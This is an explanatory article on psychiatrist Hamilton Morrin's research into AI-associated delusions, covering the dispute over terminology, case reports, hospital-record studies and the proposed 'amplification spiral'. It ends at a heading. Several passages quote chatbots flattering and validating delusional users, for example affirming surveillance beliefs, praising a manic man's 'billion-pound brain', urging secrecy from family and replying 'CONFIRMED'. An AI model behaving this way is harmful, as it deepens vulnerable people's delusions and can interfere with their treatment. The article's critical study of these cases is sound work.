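# Hamilton Morrin on whether AI chatbots amplify delusions and psychosis

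## Hamilton Morrin, his papers and his choice of words

Hamilton Morrin is a psychiatrist and researcher at King's College London who studies how conversations with AI chatbots affect people's beliefs and mental health. As lead author, he put the paper *Delusions by design* online with his colleagues in July 2025, and they published a revised version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. Morrin argues that an agreeable chatbot can validate a delusional belief and help build on it. He also says nobody has yet shown that chatbots cause psychosis in people with no prior vulnerability, a reservation that headlines about his work have sometimes left out.

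Morrin has been at King's College London since 2013, according to the university's profile page, *Hamilton Morrin*. He took degrees in medicine and medical genetics there, and is now a psychiatry registrar (a doctor in specialist training) at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust while he completes a PhD on a Wellcome Trust doctoral fellowship. He also studies functional neurological disorder, in which people have symptoms such as weakness or seizures without the structural damage that would usually explain them. His chatbot research is part of the work of LAMBDA (Looking After Minds and Brains in the Digital Age), a research group he jointly leads. OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT figures in cases he has written about, funds a project on AI-associated mental health harms for which he is principal investigator. ISPS-US's speaker biography, *Hamilton Morrin*, also mentions his work with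 The Human Line Project, which runs a support group for people who have experienced such harms.

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with strong conviction despite clear evidence against it, such as the belief that a satellite is tracking them or that they have a messianic mission. Psychosis is a wider term for a serious loss of contact with reality. It may include delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing voices) and disorganised thinking, which psychiatrists call thought disorder and notice mainly in speech that is hard to follow. Psychosis can occur in schizophrenia, in mania and after heavy drug use. The chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate.

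### What prompted the work

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatric researcher at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, two years before Morrin's preprint, that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises his reasoning that the exchange feels realistic, while the technology is so complex that users understand little of it, which leaves room for paranoia. His warning began as a "gut feeling" from trying out ChatGPT, he says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Chatbot users and, more often, their relatives then began writing to him. He now goes further than Morrin and says he is "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, though he adds that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

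By the spring of 2025, journalists were reporting on people who had developed strange and sometimes dangerous beliefs during intensive chatbot use, and the phrases "AI psychosis" and "ChatGPT psychosis" spread with the stories. Morrin and a colleague had also seen patients whose delusions chatbots had validated, but the team took most of its material from press accounts. Østergaard wanted psychiatry to rely on more than such accounts, and called for clinicians to write up patients they had examined themselves.

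### The papers

The preprint *Delusions by design* went online on 10 July 2025 on PsyArXiv, a server where psychologists share papers before peer review, and the team revised it until 22 August. Psychiatrists had previously concentrated on chatbots built for therapy. The paper's abstract focuses on general-purpose chatbots, which people with mental illness would be using anyway, daily and for all sorts of reasons. Morrin and his colleagues collected press cases, suggested how a chatbot might mirror and amplify a delusion, and outlined some safeguards. They also saw possible benefits, such as a chatbot serving as a "benign and predictable conversational anchor" for someone unwell.

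The version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* is a Personal View, the journal's format for argued opinion. It expanded the collection of cases to 20 and added a model of how a person moves from first using a chatbot to acting on a delusion. It also renamed the phenomenon in its main title, "Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models", and the word "psychosis" no longer appears in the title or subtitle.

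Two papers followed in June 2026. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) described a man whom doctors had examined and treated, and who gave them the transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. Østergaard had asked for this sort of evidence, which the press cases rarely supply. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review that Morrin wrote with Marc Augustin of the Protestant University of Applied Sciences in Bochum and Thomas Pollak of King's, appeared twelve days later. It proposes an "amplification spiral", in which three chatbot traits combine to strengthen a delusion.

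Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) published a conference abstract in *European Psychiatry* on 31 July 2026, again titled *Delusions by design*. In it they summarise the project for clinicians and propose, among other things, that knowledge of AI should become a basic psychiatric skill. Although the abstract came out after the Lancet paper, it probably reflects an earlier stage of the work, since it draws on about 15 cases and cites nothing newer than 2025.

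Morrin's most recent paper, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026), is more philosophical. The three treat the clinical cases as the visible extreme of something milder and much more common. They call it "vertigo", a loosening of the criteria by which people ordinarily decide what counts as a mind or a trustworthy source of knowledge. They suggest that talking to chatbots, or merely living amid public talk about AI, can bring it on. They offer no new data on how many people it affects. Morrin's earlier work started from people already vulnerable to psychosis, and this paper extends the focus to the population at large.

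### Why he avoids "AI psychosis"

Morrin has said that the popular label "AI psychosis" may be a misnomer, because the reports showed delusions and little else. He made this point on a podcast from the research firm GlobalData, which Pharmaceutical Technology wrote up in August 2025. In *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, a Scientific American interview from the same month, he said the people in the press cases had plainly delusional beliefs but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would point to "a more chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia".

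James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's and one of Morrin's co-authors, told *Wired* in September 2025 that "AI delusional disorder would be a better term." O'Toole (2025) copied the passage to a linguists' mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. Delusional disorder is an existing diagnosis for people who have lasting delusions without the other features of schizophrenia. Morrin's own phrase, "AI-associated delusions", commits him to less, since he can use it without asserting a disorder or a cause.

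What the term implies about cause depends on its definition, which has changed. The Lancet paper uses it for delusional beliefs whose content, conviction or evolution is linked in time with sustained AI use, according to *We Build Around It*, a response by valethrum, a writer with a clinical practice who belongs to a community of AI-companion users. That definition leaves the cause open. Three months later, Augustin and colleagues defined the same term as persistent false beliefs "actively co-constructed and elaborated through sustained AI interaction", so a case qualifies only if a chatbot helped to make the belief. Yet the same three authors write that no reported case has established a causal relationship, and that a chatbot may have been drawn into a psychosis already under way. The Lancet definition fits that caveat better.

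The argument from missing hallucinations is also weaker than it looks. Journalists do not carry out psychiatric examinations and may never have asked about voices. Morrin allowed for this on the podcast, where he limited his claim to what people had "reported anecdotally". Psychiatrists also do not require hallucinations to call something psychosis. The patient whom Shah and Morrin describe denied having any but was still diagnosed with a manic episode with psychotic features, based partly on fixed grandiose delusions, and their report has "psychosis" in its title. A better reason to avoid "AI psychosis" is that it sounds like the name of a distinct illness caused by AI, and nobody has established that one exists.

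Morrin adopted this vocabulary over time. The subtitle of *Delusions by design* asks how everyday AIs "might be fuelling psychosis", although the abstract keeps some distance from "AI psychosis" by putting it in quotation marks after "so-called". The Independent's article on the preprint, *ChatGPT is fuelling psychosis, doctors warn*, reports that he described chatbot psychosis as a "genuine phenomenon" that researchers are only beginning to understand. Only "genuine phenomenon" is in quotation marks, however, and "chatbot psychosis" is in the newspaper's own prose. Calling the phenomenon genuine is compatible with his later caution about terminology, since a real phenomenon can have a bad name. The conference abstract mixes the old and new wording, keeping the earlier title but using "AI-associated delusions" in the text.

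John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Harvard University (2026) that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from what the press describes. He and two co-authors split "AI psychosis" into several phenomena, according to whether the chatbot sets off new symptoms, worsens existing ones, helps to write a harmful narrative, or is only the subject of the delusion. This goes further than Morrin's renaming, which still puts all those people in one group. Augustin and colleagues have since adopted part of the scheme, treating new and worsened symptoms as separate pathways.

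Others have kept the phrase and hedged it. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use it "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" and propose no new diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use it as shorthand for psychosis that AI either induces or accompanies, so the term doesn't distinguish between the two, which is the point in dispute. In October 2026, Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* still used "AI-induced psychosis" for the subject of a study of hospital records.

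So Morrin's term has not displaced the popular one, which has drifted from its medical meaning. Pollak and colleagues observe that a public figure who declares an AI conscious can now expect to be accused of AI psychosis. Becca Caddy, who wrote TechRadar's *'They find themselves obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care'* (August 2026), had heard people apply the term to bosses, partners and relatives, and wondered whether it was becoming a word for anyone who relies too much on AI.

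### In the press

Morrin has given many interviews since the preprint came out. His King's profile lists outlets including *TIME*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Der Spiegel* and BBC News, as well as a TEDx talk. His message in the summer of 2025 was fairly consistent. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Independent, he complained that some public commentary had "veered into moral panic territory", and said the more interesting question was how systems designed to affirm and engage might interact with the known cognitive vulnerabilities of psychosis. "We're not dealing with this new epidemic," he said on the GlobalData podcast, pointing out that if chatbots were producing psychosis out of nowhere, emergency departments would be seeing a huge rise in patients, and they were not. He also discussed who is at risk on the 28 August 2025 episode of The Guardian's *Science Weekly* podcast, *'AI psychosis':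 could chatbots fuel delusional thinking?*

The Independent was less careful. It opened its article by saying that chatbots "are pushing people towards psychosis", and attributed this to the study. The abstract of *Delusions by design* mentions reports suggesting that chatbots "may contribute to the onset or exacerbation of psychotic symptoms"; the newspaper quoted the same phrase without the "may". Morrin's team wrote of a "growing concern" that chatbots may blur the boundaries of reality, and the newspaper changed this to "growing evidence" that they do. It also omitted the abstract's caveat about people with no existing vulnerability. Only Pollak, who told the newspaper that psychiatric disorders "rarely appear out of nowhere", raised that side of the argument.

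Something similar happened in June 2026, when Dupré (2026) covered the amplification spiral for the technology site Futurism. Her article is measured and describes the spiral as a framework for how chatbots "may" reinforce false beliefs. But its headline, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, is about a cause and uses the label that Morrin avoids. Augustin and colleagues had called their spiral a device for generating hypotheses and "not an account of demonstrated causation".

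Some of the overstatement is Morrin's own. His most quotable line in 2025 was that people used to have delusions about technology and now have them with it, "for the very first time", as he said on the podcast. The June 2026 review presents this as a working hypothesis and leaves open whether the mechanism is new or an old one intensified. He also told Scientific American that current AI "can truly be said to be agential", meaning that it pursues goals of its own, but the review states that its descriptions of chatbot behaviour imply no agency or inner states. On both points, the later, more cautious wording better reflects what he can defend.

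By August 2026 he was presenting the work mainly to fellow professionals. He was the featured speaker in a webinar with Torous, JMIR Publications' *The AI Echo Chamber* (2026). Its subtitle describes chatbots that "validate and amplify delusional beliefs" and doesn't include the word "psychosis". *Philosophical vertigo*, from the same month, is his latest substantial statement. His King's College London profile lists events for the autumn but no new statements. One of the events is a LAMBDA discussion on 26 November titled "Here Be Monsters".

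## The reported cases and whether chatbots caused them

For the preprint, Morrin and his colleagues examined news articles from April to June 2025 that described 17 cases in detail, according to Sapatkin's *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (2025). The version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* has 20 cases, also from the media, while Morrin's conference abstract gives "n≈15". The abstract has the smallest number even though it draws on case reports and preliminary research as well as media accounts, probably because its count was early and rounded.

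They had little else to use. When Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues described a patient of their own in *You're Not Crazy* at the end of 2025, they knew of only one earlier report in the psychiatric literature. The patient in that report became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. That was a poisoning, and has little to do with whether conversation can feed a delusion.

### Three themes and a common course

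The same themes appear in every version of Morrin's work. Some people believed that they were having a spiritual awakening, had a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* mentions a 29-year-old mother of two who came to believe that ChatGPT could facilitate "interdimensional communication". Others believed that the chatbot was a sentient or godlike being. Buck and Maheux also mention a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who became preoccupied with "Juliet", an AI entity, and came to believe that OpenAI executives had killed it. He threatened to kill the executives, and police killed him after he attacked officers with a knife.

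The third theme is romantic or emotional attachment. Augustin and colleagues retell a press account of a man who regarded Xia, a persona of Google's Gemini chatbot, as his partner, and who wrote that he was in "full panic mode" when he thought he could no longer reach her. The themes overlap, since anyone who believes a chatbot loves them also believes it has a mind. Grandiosity, an inflated belief in one's own importance or powers, appears in all three. According to valethrum's account of the Lancet paper, it was present in 15 of the 20 cases. It is also a typical feature of mania, which several of the patients described below turned out to have.

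Morrin and his colleagues noticed that some of the cases followed a similar course. People began with everyday tasks, came to trust the chatbot, and moved on to personal, emotional or philosophical questions. Their interest then narrowed to a few themes, which the chatbot's replies amplified, until they were, in the preprint's words, "epistemically unmoored" from the reality other people share. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues recount on a psychiatry podcast's website that the woman who believed in interdimensional communication had started by asking for advice about her marriage. The Lancet paper's model adds a last stage, in which the person acts on the belief.

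valethrum reports that this course was visible in at least nine of the 20 cases, so it may be missing from as many as 11. It is also less distinctive than it sounds. Nearly everybody who uses a chatbot starts with something practical, and many go on to personal questions without becoming ill. The step that needs explaining is the one from personal questions to fixation, and for that step the press accounts rely mostly on what users and their families remembered afterwards.

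### What press cases cannot show

Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up, so it is often unclear whether someone developed a new psychosis, had an undiagnosed illness that got worse, or held odd beliefs that a psychiatrist would not have called delusions. A newspaper's statement that the person had no history of mental illness isn't enough to tell. Pierre and colleagues list what a careful history might have found, including a mild or undiagnosed mood disorder, a relative with psychosis, lack of sleep, cannabis, prescription stimulants and a long-standing interest in the paranormal.

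The stories are also a skewed sample, because people make the news when something dramatic has happened to them. Nobody knows how many others talk to chatbots for just as many hours and come to no harm. To find out whether heavy use raises the risk of delusions, researchers would need to compare how often heavy and light users become ill, but the press covers only some of the heavy users who became ill and hardly anyone else.

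Morrin concedes most of this. Sapatkin reports that, according to the preprint, it was impossible to tell which people had risk factors beforehand. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Deeley and Pollak describe the cases as "presumably infrequent", but call this judgement provisional because nobody had done epidemiological or surveillance studies.

In the conference abstract, Morrin and his colleagues are a little bolder, concluding that current evidence indicates reinforcement of delusional beliefs "rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia", meaning schizophrenia in someone with no earlier illness. But people can become psychotic in other illnesses too. Even if a chatbot never caused schizophrenia, it might still set off a brief delusional episode or a mania in someone who had been well. The press cases contain too little evidence to establish or rule out a new illness,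 so the statement in the preprint's abstract that it is "not clear" whether this has happened is easier to defend.

### Trigger, amplifier or subject matter

A chatbot could set off a delusion, worsen an existing one, or merely feature in it, as radios and satellites did for earlier patients. Torous, with Flathers and Roux, published a typology that names these roles. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*: "catalyst" for new symptoms in a previously healthy person, "amplifier" for worsening existing symptoms, and "object" for delusions about the AI itself. The fourth role, "coauthor" of a harmful narrative, can overlap with the others, since a chatbot might help to write a delusion whether or not it started it.

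Morrin mainly argues that chatbots can amplify delusions, and he has reservations about whether they act as a catalyst for them. To tell which happened in a patient, a doctor has to know whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first. This is difficult because someone who is becoming psychotic or manic may stay up all night writing to a chatbot as a result. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, using a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. High scorers were no more likely than the rest to have tried generative AI, but among the 846 people who had used it, 22% of high scorers did so several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. A single survey cannot establish whether the symptoms led to the heavy use or the other way round.

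A chatbot could also be a cause of psychosis in someone who was already vulnerable, by acting as a trigger. The chair of psychiatry quoted in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* says that psychosis often starts after a triggering event, such as a first experience with a strong drug or a romantic breakup, in someone with an underlying vulnerability. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that AI can "spark the downward spiral" but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

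Even if every case involved a vulnerable person, chatbots might still have caused some of the cases. Morrin's reservation is hard to refute as it stands, because once somebody is psychotic, doctors can nearly always find something to call a vulnerability. It would be testable if "vulnerability" meant something a doctor could have recorded before the psychosis began, such as an earlier illness, an affected relative or drug use.

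### Patients whom doctors examined

By that standard, most of the published clinical cases fit Morrin's position. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He had already been diagnosed with first-episode psychosis and was taking medication when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have worsened his illness or slowed his recovery, but it came too late to have started the psychosis.

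*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and a week without sleep. With those symptoms, a doctor would first suspect a physical illness affecting the brain, and the messages alone cannot show what role the chatbot played.

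The man Shah and Morrin described had no psychiatric history, but he had taken a large amount of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for about five hours over six nights. They consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT "speculative". But he refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice. A chatbot can therefore interfere with treatment even when it didn't cause the illness.

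The patient in Pierre and colleagues' report is harder to classify. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. At first it warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew over another sleepless night, it assured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, where her delusions resolved with medication.

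Pierre and his colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had "clearly" helped to form her delusions. But she also had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant, had hardly slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later she became psychotic again, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and she had lost sleep while travelling. By then she was using a newer version of ChatGPT, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The second episode suggests that she could become psychotic without a chatbot's validation, which makes the chatbot's role in the first episode look less decisive.

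A Danish case made public in August 2026 is the best evidence against Morrin's reservation. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, used ChatGPT for his master's thesis and then for advice about himself. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment, and he felt the reply "knew" him. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, and his family eventually took him to hospital. The final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

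The usual alternative explanations are weak in his case. He took no drugs or medication and drank little, his physical examination and blood tests were normal, and his smartwatch recorded around eight hours of sleep most nights. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. His psychiatrist later read the whole chat log. The psychiatrists who wrote up the case, including Østergaard, say they cannot know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they agree with the patient that he would not have fallen ill without it.

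That conclusion is stronger than a single case allows. The man was under severe stress, with a relative dying and both parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses. A first manic episode can appear in a person's twenties without warning, and seven months is too short to rule out bipolar disorder. He also made the connection to ChatGPT himself, about six months after discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases. Still, a doctor examining him beforehand would probably have found no vulnerability, so the report makes de novo psychosis a realistic possibility.

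### What hospital records add

Case reports cannot show how often this happens. Østergaard and two colleagues searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, written between September 2022 and June 2025, according to PsyPost. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, or about seven in every 10,000. The 38 include people whose self-harm or eating disorders got worse, so the number with delusions is smaller. Because everyone in the records was already a psychiatric patient, the search provides little evidence about whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

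Bergson and colleagues did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026 for AI-related keywords, and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, which left 73 people. In 28 of them, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis, and the researchers called this group "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and the other 28 had delusions involving AI but no record of chatbot use.

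Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 whose delusions merely involved AI. A first psychotic episode can follow other mental illness, so this doesn't mean that most of the "AI psychosis" patients had been well until they used a chatbot, which would contradict Morrin. Of those 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, 24 had received outpatient treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. At least five had both an earlier psychiatric admission and a first psychotic episode, because 16 and 17 add up to 33, five more than the number of patients.

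The researchers also sorted the 28 patients by the typology:

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier | 18 |
| Object | 6 |
| Catalyst | 3 |
| Coauthor | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

The raters must have put at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients in a category other than catalyst, because there were only three catalyst cases. This fits Morrin's view that chatbots mostly amplify delusions. The support is weak, though, because the raters relied on short mentions in clinical notes and a scheme that nobody has validated clinically, and two of them agreed on only 83% of the cases. Doctors may also question patients more closely about recent events during a first psychotic episode, which would inflate the 61%.

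Both searches found very few patients, which fits Morrin's 2025 remark that emergency departments were not seeing a surge. But chatbot use appears in a record only if somebody mentioned it and somebody else wrote it down. The Danish man told emergency staff that some of his ideas had come up while he was writing to ChatGPT, and nobody followed it up. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford have planned a study that should help by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

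### OpenAI's 0.07%

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 560,000 people, the largest number in this debate.

This is an estimate of how many people showed such signs while using ChatGPT, whatever the reason. Some of the 800 million users would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots. The 560,000 could include someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions a delusion while asking for a recipe, or someone with mania and no delusions. The weekly figures can't be added together, because the same people may be counted in more than one week.

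The count is also uncertain. Shah and Morrin point out that it rests on automated analysis and has not been peer reviewed. When a condition is this rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up 400,000 of the 560,000. It could also miss people who are deluded but whose messages don't show it.

Bergson and colleagues say that their estimate, 28 of 215,712 patients or 0.013%, "converges" with OpenAI's. Both percentages are small, but OpenAI's is more than five times as large, and they measure different things. Their Vanderbilt figure is the share of mental health patients whose notes over more than three years described a chatbot worsening their psychosis. OpenAI's is the share of all users, most of them not psychiatric patients, whose messages in a single week showed possible signs of psychosis or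 mania.

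## How an agreeable chatbot could strengthen a delusion

People have had delusions involving machines for at least two centuries. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with James Tilly Matthews, a patient described in 1810, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of outside control became more common after radio and television arrived. Among 201 patients with delusions at a US clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 had delusions that involved technology, often phones, social media or algorithms.

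The people in these histories did not need to use a technology to have delusions about it. Several psychiatrists have reported internet delusions in patients who had never been online. A radio or satellite gives a delusion its theme, and the patient supplies the rest. Morrin argues that because a chatbot answers, people can now develop a delusion *with* a machine as well as about one.

Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson, two psychologists in Sweden, think the novelty is overstated. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), they call the phenomenon "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", since psychotic people have always drawn on the media around them. But they also accept that a conversational machine makes it easier to collude with a delusion, which is most of what Morrin argues. Morrin conceded in June 2026 that a new mechanism remains unproven. Neither side thinks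 there is a new illness, but they disagree about how much the conversation adds.

The historical argument fits some patients better than others. The Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use were much like earlier patients whose delusions involved radios. But borrowing a theme from the culture doesn't fully explain why other patients seemed to get worse from using chatbots, unless their heavy use was itself a symptom.

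### Why chatbots agree

Chatbots tend to agree with their users partly because of how companies train them. After a company trains a language model on a large amount of text, people rate or compare its replies, and engineers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. If raters like replies that agree with them, the chatbot becomes more agreeable, even though nobody intended this. Chancellor, the Minnesota computer scientist, told Scientific American that models "get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like". Companies now also train chatbots on written principles, but human ratings still matter.

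Some evidence suggests that users reward replies that could mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic collaborators, found that among conversations rated by users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, those that risked distorting the user's view of reality got a thumbs-up more often than average. Friendliness may add to the problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites research in which training a model to be warmer made it validate more incorrect beliefs.

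Morrin calls the result "a sort of echo chamber for one". In an ordinary echo chamber, people hear their opinions repeated by others who share them, but here the only other voice is a chatbot that mostly repeats the user's own ideas in more fluent prose. A friend would eventually get bored, annoyed or worried, which might make the user stop and think, but a chatbot will carry on for as long as the user does. Augustin and colleagues mention a man with no previous mental illness who had spent more than 300 hours talking to one.

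### The amplification spiral

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin divide this agreeableness into three traits that they think reinforce one another. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are signalling to each other with their porch lights.

1. **Linguistic alignment.** The chatbot copies the form of his language. It also writes about "signalling", in a similar tone, so his interpretation starts to sound like a plain description.
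2. **Hyperpersonalised generation.** It adds material that fits him in particular. If he mentioned a quarrel over a fence last week, the reply may connect it to the lights, and the neighbours now have a motive.
3. **Sycophancy.** It approves. It compliments him on noticing the pattern and doesn't ask whether the lights are on a timer.

The user comes back more certain, with a longer story, and the chatbot's next reply builds on it. This can happen because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far as well as on its training. The more the conversation has been about neighbours sending signals, the more likely the next reply is to be about them too.

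A chatbot could have one of these traits without the others. It could copy someone's style while disagreeing with them, or flatter them without adding anything to the delusion. Augustin and colleagues suspect that sycophancy matters most, and it is the trait with the best evidence. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. This supports the step where the user returns more certain, although an attitude is very different from a delusion.

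The evidence on linguistic alignment is thinner. Researchers have found that language models adapt to a conversation partner's sentence length and choice of function words, and that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, adapted mostly in response to the user's first message. Augustin and colleagues admit that it is unknown whether this makes a delusion more likely. Copying someone's style might only make the chatbot pleasant to talk to.

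Most heavy users don't become deluded, so the three of them also consider what makes some users more vulnerable to the spiral. People with psychosis tend to jump to conclusions on very little evidence. They also tend to read intention into events, so that a flickering light seems like a message from somebody. A chatbot that supplies quick explanations and never questions the supposed intention would reinforce both habits. Isolation removes the people who might object, and lost sleep is itself a risk for psychosis and mania. A chatbot that is available at four in the morning could worsen both the isolation and the sleep loss.

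However, psychologists found those thinking habits mainly in people who were already psychotic. For someone who was previously well, Augustin and colleagues suggest that conspiracy belief and cult recruitment are better comparisons, because social influence and the absence of dissent do much to shape what people believe in those cases. So the "spiral" may be two different processes that look alike in a transcript.

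### Two documented exchanges

The best-known example in the June 2026 review comes from press reports about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who later killed his mother and himself. He asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It responded with sycophancy, replying "Great eye" and agreeing "100%" that the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis". It then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. This is hyperpersonalised generation, because another person's receipt would presumably have produced other names. On another occasion, his mother got angry when he switched off their shared printer, and the chatbot suggested that her reaction fitted someone "protecting a surveillance asset".

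Linguistic alignment is harder to find in Soelberg's chats. The phrase "glyph analysis" may echo his own vocabulary, but the quoted fragments include too little of his writing to tell, and Augustin and colleagues don't claim that it does. Their example of linguistic alignment is the man who panicked about losing Xia, his Gemini companion. The replies became short and urgent when his messages did.

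All three traits are easier to see in the transcript from Shah and Morrin's patient, the man who became manic after taking psilocybin and other drugs. When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, ChatGPT told him he had "a billion-pound brain, a billion-heart message", echoing his wording and approving of the idea. Elsewhere it counted him among artists and prophets who return with "a message wrapped in melody", which fit his plan to leave his job for a music career.

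The most worrying reply came when he asked what mania was. ChatGPT told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, then added, "But you're here, checking in, wanting care." His question was a chance to test his beliefs against reality, but the chatbot treated it as evidence that he was well. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it said they were "correct for your situation".

Some of the chatbot's replies were cautious. It advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, and when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it reinterpreted this as a change in his perception. After he recovered, he wrote that a different language model, given the same prompt, had suggested speaking to a doctor or other healthcare professional. But with the drugs and the lack of sleep, his conviction might have grown whatever the chatbot wrote, and a transcript can't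 show what he would have believed without its replies.

### Evidence from chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They used another language model to label the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

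More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance. The definition also covers reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has just said, as a good therapist does. These made up 36.3% of messages. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether 70% is unusual or typical of GPT-4o.

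After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may not have kept people talking, because someone who is already attached to a chatbot will both write romantic messages and stay longer.

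Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. They were rating what a conversation might do to someone's beliefs, and the category includes fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is a share of weekly users.

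Their results do support Morrin on how the distortion happens. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, ahead of false precision, where the chatbot gives a specific answer to something nobody could know. Invented facts were less common. In some conversations, Claude responded to claims of surveillance or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users typically followed with more elaborate claims. This is close to the spiral Morrin's group describes, and it appeared in a different company's chatbot, among people who were not recruited through a support group.

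### Testing the models

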